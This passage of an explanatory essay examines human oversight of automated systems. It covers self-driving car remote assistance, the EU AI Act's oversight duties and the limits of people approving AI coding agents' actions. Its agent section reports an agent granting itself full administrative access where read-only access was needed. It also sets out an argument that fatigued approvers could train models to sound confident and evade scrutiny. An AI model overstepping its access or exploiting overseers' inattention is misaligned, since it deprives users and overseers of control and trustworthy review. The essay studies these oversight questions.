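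Uber's driver fits this description only partly. She had seconds to act, working brakes and a clear view, and she was watching television by choice. Calling her a crumple zone could excuse a serious lapse and give other safety drivers less reason to pay attention. The company also suffered consequences. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash.

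But the driver had no say over the one-second pause, the disabled Volvo brakes or the empty passenger seat. She could have prevented this crash, while Uber could have made any driver's inattention less dangerous. Psychologists had known for decades that people monitor reliable machines badly, so a company testing cars on public roads should have planned for it. Both were responsible, and it was reasonable to hold the driver to account, but it is harder to justify her being the only person convicted. One explanation is that prosecutors can prove what one driver did with her phone much more easily than criminal negligence in decisions spread across a large company.

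### From watching to answering

Remote assistance avoids much of the difficulty of keeping a safety driver alert. The assistant does not have to watch an uneventful road, where attention would decline over time (the vigilance decrement), because the car sends an alert with each question. One assistant can also help many cars.

However, a remote assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe the software nearly always predicted that Herzberg was outside the car's path, so that prediction would not have triggered a request. Engineers could have programmed the car to request help when its classification of an object kept changing, but the assistant would have had about five seconds to receive the picture, understand it and reply. Slowing the car first would have been better.

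The software therefore still has to handle sudden hazards. On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old ran out from between stopped cars in front of a car run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who had no part in the braking, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

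### The school bus in Austin

Eleven days earlier, another assistant in Novi had dealt with a car that had already stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs used to stop traffic. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

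Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not said what images the assistant saw, how long the reply took or why it was wrong. The assistant may have seen other cars driving past and inferred that the signals were off, or the images may have been unclear. Investigators need the images exactly as they appeared on the assistant's screen to tell which explanation is right. If the stop arms were hard to see, improving the display would help more than reprimanding the assistant.

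The remote assistant did not need to answer quickly, unlike the operators in most of the drone and missile battery failures. The car had stopped safely in the opposite lanes, so it was not holding up the bus. Waiting would have delayed only the car, which had no passengers.

#### What the Board has published since

On 5 March 2026 the industry magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined this. The NTSB's page describes the wrong answer but states that the cause is still under investigation. The headline is a small example of what Elish described, since it attributes the failure to the assistant before anyone has established how Waymo designed the question, the display or the car's response.

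The NTSB's page still had only the preliminary text of 3 March when it was archived on 7 September 2026. The NTSB had meanwhile added an Austin incident of 25 March to the investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). In a brief response to the preliminary findings, Waymo said it appreciated the NTSB's work, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

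#### A software fault and a human mistake

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, and the known cause was a software fault rather than a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and moved off again. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

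Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by late November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo said its correction had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

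On 12 January the car stopped and waited for the assistant's reply. The correction could not prevent the car from passing the bus once the assistant had said the signals were off. Five weeks before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

The same letter asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Testing Waymo's comparison with human drivers requires that number. The five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin show that people break this law too, but one bus stop is little evidence of how often. Twenty illegal passes would be a rate of 0.2% if Waymo's cars had encountered 10,000 stopped buses, but 4% if they had encountered only 500.

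In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the correction was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

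### Could the car have rejected the answer?

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote assistants: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, summarises their replies. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its software "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Zoox said its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

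The companies may be right about bad advice that the sensors can contradict. If an assistant tells a car to drive through a gap and the sensors detect a wall there, the software has good evidence for refusing. According to Waymo's recall filing, the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. A car in Austin might therefore still have braked if a child had stepped out.

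But a car sends a query, such as whether a bus's signals are active, because its software is unsure of the answer. The software therefore has little basis for rejecting the reply, so the power to reject advice is weakest for the questions that the car needs a person to answer.

Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" from the assistant multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, which reduces them to about 0.18 to 1, or a 16% chance. If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance is below about 1%, so it should still wait. Assistants would have to be wrong less than once in 900 answers for a single "No" to justify driving on.

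Waymo could instead have the car ask two assistants before passing a possible school bus. With the same 2% error rate, two "No" answers would leave about a 0.4% chance that the signals were active. But if both assistants see the same unclear picture, the second answer may add little, as with the second Patriot battery's report. Under a simpler rule, the car would stay stopped until its own sensors also show that the stop arms are in, or until the bus leaves.

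In Tempe a person should have overruled the software, while in Austin the software should not have simply accepted a person's input. Always giving one of them the final say would therefore not fix both problems. It makes more sense to let either one stop the car, and to require stronger evidence before the car moves into danger. This would cause more unnecessary stops, which do little harm beside a school bus but can be dangerous on a fast road.

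### Who the assistants are

Of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote assistants overseas. It had told a Senate hearing that some worked in the Philippines. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of Waymo's remote assistants worked overseas, and the company required them to hold a local driving licence, not a US one. The other companies' assistants had US licences, except for a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

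Markey objects that road rules differ between countries and that distance adds delay and security risks. The concern about rules is reasonable, particularly for rules as specific as those on school buses. But a licence is crude evidence that an assistant knows the rules, because people can pass the driving test years before starting the job and forget much of what they learned. A better test would be to show every assistant a set of difficult pictures of buses and measure how many they get right.

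The companies reported these one-way delays between car and assistant.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 ms | Not given in the report |
| Waymo, overseas assistants | 250 ms | Not given in the report |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given in the report |
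| Zoox | Not given in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo argued that the quality of the network matters more than distance. By its own figures, the delay is a tenth of a second longer for its overseas assistants, but that matters only if the car is moving or the scene is changing fast. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in that time. If the car is stopped beside a bus, the extra delay matters little, because the assistant needs far longer than that to read the question. Delay is a bigger concern for Tesla, which told Markey that its assistants can steer a car remotely at up to 10 mph. His report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent figure for giving advice.

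The remote assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing and its longer delay do not explain the wrong answer. A missing US licence probably doesn't either, since the unlicensed staff Waymo described were overseas. Moving every assistant to the United States would not have prevented the one mistake documented in Markey's report, though it might have other benefits.

#### How often do they intervene?

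All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. They stressed that their software does the driving and can operate safely without assistance. Most also distinguished advising the car from driving it remotely. Some said a car that loses contact with its assistant can stop safely on its own, typically by pulling over.

That distinction is fair, but it does not justify keeping the number secret, because the risk from wrong answers depends on how many questions the cars send. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. If the cars sent one question every 100 miles and assistants got one in 1,000 wrong, there would be 20 wrong answers a week. At one question every 10,000 miles, there would be one wrong answer every five weeks.

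Publishing only the number of questions that cars send to remote assistants could backfire, because companies would look more advanced if their cars sent fewer, even though some questions are warranted, as the one in Austin was. Regulators should also require companies to report how often the answers were wrong, which kinds of question produced the errors, and how often the software rejected an answer. Companies could find most of these errors by reviewing a random sample of recordings, which would show what happened after each answer.

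### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at junctions. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

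An average ratio of cars to assistants doesn't show this danger, and neither does the fan-out estimate for drones. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute, and they normally receive ten. If a power cut raises the number to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. Doubling the staff would reduce that wait to two and a half minutes, but the extra assistants would have little to do on most days.

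Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This is sensible if the software already handles these junctions well, because a stationary car in a junction can block a fire engine. But it also means fewer human checks, so Waymo needs evidence that those checks rarely caught mistakes. The company could get this evidence from the recordings of 20 December by counting how often an assistant told a car to wait when the software was ready to go.

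## The EU's legal duty of human oversight and tests of whether it works

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 covers who oversees them. Neither article specifies how many of a system's mistakes an overseer must catch.

### What the law requires

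The Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including ranking job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan, marking exams and recognising people's faces from a distance. Other systems are high-risk because they keep regulated products such as lifts or medical devices safe.

The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

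- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last ability is easy to provide for software that ranks job applicants, because nobody is harmed while it is off. But software that helps direct aircraft needs a backup that can take over, since the aircraft can't stop and wait.

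The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks because the provider must only enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, not show that they resist it. Training alone does not prevent the bias.

Article 26, as published on the European Commission's website, separately requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. A rule like this would have barred the US border agency from letting a pilot who had not finished training fly its drone near Nogales without an instructor. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

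Many companies seem to treat human oversight as paperwork. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for rejecting a bad recommendation, but not whether that person has the time or authority to do it.

#### Drones and cars

Article 14 would not apply directly to any of the aircraft, weapons or cars in the earlier cases, even in Europe. The Act exempts military systems, and only a few of its articles apply to civil drones and cars, which have their own safety laws. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules that involve AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". It could therefore write an oversight duty for drones that is weaker or more precise than Article 14. Since July 2026 the EU has treated machinery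 similarly, but the Commission must add requirements for machinery that reflect the Act's.

### When the duties begin

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

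The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what it means for people to oversee a system "effectively". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying both articles, but the regulation says only that such support should be ready "in due time".

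Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the starting date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also applies to later copies of the same model. A company could therefore launch a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Most software companies update their products often, so the effect of the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change.

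The regulation also weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter and still requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be trained.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has tested whether people correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans.

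The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

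Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

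The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Beforehand, 51% of the professionals had said they preferred male applicants and 60% that they preferred Germans, with people in each country favouring their own. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Some overrode the fair model's advice in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred.

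The Joint Research Centre's policy team first wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024) and later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both can be true if overseers gave the advice limited weight and the warning about discrimination did not reduce that weight further.

In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

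The experiment met many of Article 14's requirements. The professionals knew about the model's bias, saw how it had reached each grade and could disregard its advice. But they were not told to prevent discrimination, and their pay gave them a reason to follow any model they thought accurate. The results are therefore stronger evidence about people who use AI advice than about people whose job is to check it, though in a hiring department one manager will often do both.

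Ignoring the advice may also have been sensible. The generic models' reported accuracy was about 91%, which seems too high for predicting a stranger's skill at addition or whether they repay a loan from six rough characteristics. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, and they accept that this may have inflated the accuracy figure.

#### Why one case at a time is not enough

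Discrimination is particularly hard for an individual overseer to catch because it may not be visible in any single decision. Suppose a model recommends the man in 70% of pairs where a man and a woman are equally qualified. In 12 such pairs it would recommend about eight men, but a model that chose at random would recommend eight or more men about 19% of the time. In 1,000 pairs it would recommend about 700 men, which would almost never happen by chance.

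Someone who analyses all the recommendations together can therefore find a bias that a careful manager would miss. Removing the bias before anyone uses the model is better still. The fair model in the experiment reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so a company also has to check its managers' final choices.

### Would a second person help?

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for the police, border control, and migration and asylum authorities. Those authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

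Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each checker catches 70% of the wrong matches but also rejects 5% of the right ones. One checker would let 30 wrong matches through. Two checkers who made their mistakes independently would let nine through, but the number of right matches rejected would rise from 45 to about 88. This is worthwhile if a wrong match could lead to an arrest. But if both checkers struggle with the same blurred images, the second might catch only a fifth of the wrong matches that the first missed, which would leave 24.

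An aviation experiment gives reason to doubt that a second person improves oversight much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks. An automated aid reported problems and recommended actions, but sometimes made mistakes. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had not reported, and as likely to follow a wrong recommendation that their other instruments contradicted.

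Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of problems they missed. This is mildly encouraging for face recognition, because confirming a false match means following a wrong recommendation.

The experiment tested the EU's rule only indirectly, because crew members work together while the law requires two separate checks. Two people who share a screen can each assume the other has looked properly. Gaube and colleagues saw a similar risk when planning oversight for a hiring system with two overseers, and concluded each needed a clearly defined role.

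A deployer could make the two checks more independent by hiding each person's answer from the other until both have decided. It could also hide the system's confidence score, which might sway them both. If the second person only sees a form that a colleague has already signed, the second check probably adds little to the first.

### The case against oversight rules

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on such rules at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by computer, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to have a "meaningful" part in the decision. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

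He also thinks a rule that requires human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. Suppose a city buys software that wrongly flags many families for benefit fraud. The public might object if the software stopped payments automatically, so the city has a caseworker approve each decision. If the caseworker approves nearly everything, the families are hardly better off, but the city can say that a person decides every case. When a mistake comes to light, the caseworker becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone the city and the software company can blame.

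Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly argued while the AI Act was still a draft that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

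#### The duty as a design requirement

The best defence of Article 14 is that it mainly regulates how companies build their systems. The safety driver in Tempe heard no alert when the car began its one-second pause before braking, and only Uber could have added one. A duty to make systems easier to oversee can make companies fix faults like this, even if overseers still make mistakes.

Article 14 also treats oversight as an addition to the Act's other requirements, particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met them. Gaube and colleagues read it this way, describing oversight as one layer of a wider system for managing risk. A provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who checks it, because the Act regulates accuracy separately. The Act's penalties apply to the organisations that supply and use the system, not to the employee who approved a bad recommendation,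 though an employer could still blame that employee.

These points answer part of Green's objection by showing that the duty can improve a system's design, but they don't show that the person using it will catch its errors. Gaube and colleagues write that having overseers does not guarantee lower risk. The remaining disagreement is about who should have to produce evidence that oversight works, and when. Green's proposal would make an agency wait until it has that evidence, whereas the Act lets it start once it has met the legal requirements. If the oversight then turns out not to work, the people the agency makes decisions about are harmed.

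Green's position seems right for systems that can take away someone's income or freedom, provided an agency can gather the evidence this requires in a limited trial. The Act comes closest to this position where it requires public bodies, and some companies such as lenders, to assess a system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. They have to describe their human oversight in that assessment, but describing oversight is much weaker evidence that it works than testing it.

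A realistic test of human oversight can require thousands of cases. A benefits office could mix 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' normal work and, before any family was affected, correct the ones they approved. If the caseworkers caught 70, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 60% and 78%. But people find rare errors harder to spot, so the planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. If 1% of recommendations are normally wrong, the office would need to spread the 100 planted errors over about 10,000 cases.

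### Specifying the overseer's task

Before testing an overseer, a company has to decide what the overseer should do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also finds and corrects bad output. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Article 14 does not specify which aim oversight must meet to count as effective.

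The framework includes a template for planning oversight. The company first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. It then describes who will oversee the system, what tools they will have, and how they will monitor it, judge risks, make decisions and intervene. The template separates checks on individual outputs from longer-term checks on the system and on whether the company is following the rules.

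In the air traffic control example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends route changes. It can fail when resolving one conflict creates another, or when it lacks information that the controller has. The table summarizes the plan.

| Type of oversight | Who does it | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Predictions, alerts and recommended routes, continuously | Accept, change or override a recommendation, ask a pilot, or switch off a function |
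| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Error patterns weekly or monthly, and replays of incidents | Redesign or retrain the system, or switch to a backup |
| Compliance | Auditors and compliance officers | Records and safety reports, in routine audits and after serious incidents | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend the system |

The controller's job here is much more specific than preventing harm in general. A controller can compare a recommended route with the radar and choose from a known set of responses. Writing the plan also exposed two weaknesses, heavy workload and possible confusion between a controller and a supervisor over who was responsible for what. Many air traffic organisations have a basic backup that lets all the aircraft land if the main system fails completely.

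In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI scores recorded interviews. Its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A warning tool therefore shows the hiring manager how good the sound and transcript are, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant directly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for this kind of guidance.

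The air traffic plan still does not say how long a controller has to judge a recommendation or how many unsafe ones the controller must catch. Its main measures are safety incidents and late arrivals. Serious incidents are rare in air traffic control, so oversight could get much worse before it showed in the incident count.

The logs could provide better measures. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and controllers reject 30. Replaying those 30 might show that seven were unsafe and 23 were fine. That would not give the catch rate, because the other three unsafe recommendations are among the 970 that the controllers accepted. Replaying a random 100 of those would miss all three about 72% of the time. The organisation would need to replay all 970, preferably with software other than the AI that made the recommendations.

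## People approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer. A developer might ask one to fix a bug in a shop's refund page. The model writes a command, such as a search of the code for the word "refund". A program runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next one. This continues until the model judges that it has finished.

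A developer using a coding agent can approve its plan before it starts, approve each action as it comes up, or read the finished code before it goes into use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was designed to ask before it runs a command or changes a file.

Approving an AI agent's work is supervisory control, as with a drone, and here too the machine is usually right. But the agent waits for an answer, so the person approving the work doesn't have to decide in four seconds. Developers can also test code before anyone depends on it, and undo many mistakes afterwards.

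An AI agent's errors are often harder to see than a drone leaving its route. A refund page can issue refunds correctly and still let strangers read customers' addresses. The agent may also know more than the person checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. An overseer who didn't know what that role allowed would have seen nothing wrong. This problem matters more as more people who can't code use agents, because they can tell whether the page issues refunds but not whether it stores card numbers safely.

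### What people approve and what they catch

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take an action. A perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic says users can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Someone who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 requests would need 50 minutes. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

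Anthropic measured the catch rate directly. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a harmless request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI model that checks commands before they run, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts give this breakdown:

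| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the AI check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 5% of the dangerous commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

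Anthropic sells the product and gains if agents can run longer without stopping, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The testers' own work was not at risk, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The announcement also doesn't include how often the AI check wrongly blocks a command. Such a mistake usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

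Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission requests switched off. For those users, the AI check adds a check where there was none. Anthropic made the AI check the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

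Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt more often, according to an Anthropic study reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

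These users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on it, where they watch and interrupt. They may interrupt more because they are watching closely, but someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, says part of the shift may also come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves. Nobody has reported whether the interruptions catch more errors than the approvals did.

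### How much of the code people read

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the product's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes.

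The company reached its target after ten months. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

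| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company now made 310 changes for every 100 it used to make, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People commented on about 65 of the 310 changes, up from 39 of the original 100, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

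Despite this, the share of changes that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence of how well the reviews worked, because better code could offset worse reviewing. Suppose 10% of changes used to contain a fault and reviewers caught 60% of those, so 4% of all changes went into use with a fault. If AI reduced the faults to 5% of changes but reviewers caught only 20% of them, 4% would still go into use with a fault.

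A count of reverts also includes only faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and developers may fix a fault with a new change instead of a revert. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

An approval without a comment is not necessarily careless, since the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Reviewers did give AI-written changes some scrutiny. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, these changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

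*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend across 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. The share of AI-assisted changes they reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

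Longer changes may explain part of this drop. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who kept leaving one comment on each median-length change would leave 43% fewer comments per line, even if they paid each change as much attention as before.

Code reviewers now use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. AI probably helps reviewers with unfamiliar code, but a reviewer who starts from an AI summary may overlook whatever the summary leaves out.

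### Do agents wear out their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. They reason that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because agents are meant to handle open-ended tasks, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. This is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and benefits from approving them.

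The agent produces reasoning, commands and code faster than the user can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators.

The argument concludes that if a company treats approvals as a sign of good work when training its next model, a tired user who approves anything that sounds fluent and confident will teach the model to sound the same way. Its mistakes then become harder to spot, and the cycle repeats with the model after it.

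Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the claim about fatigue, since the testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds within a session. But people may recover after a break, so the drop isn't evidence of lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting damage on research from other fields, developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The essay study is weak evidence about whether a programmer can still find a fault. Mitchell and colleagues present the training cycle as a possibility, and nobody has measured it in agents.

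Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent takes actions the user must authorise, while a search engine only returns a page for the user to judge. The difference is real, but users' move from approving steps to interrupting the agent suggests that they are adapting anyway, for better or worse. Others say that clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but say that even wrong explanations can increase people's trust, and that no display can prevent fatigue in a long session.

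Their remedies include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one decision, and planting known errors to test whether the overseer is still paying attention. They also recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and a rule that people shouldn't approve work they benefit from.

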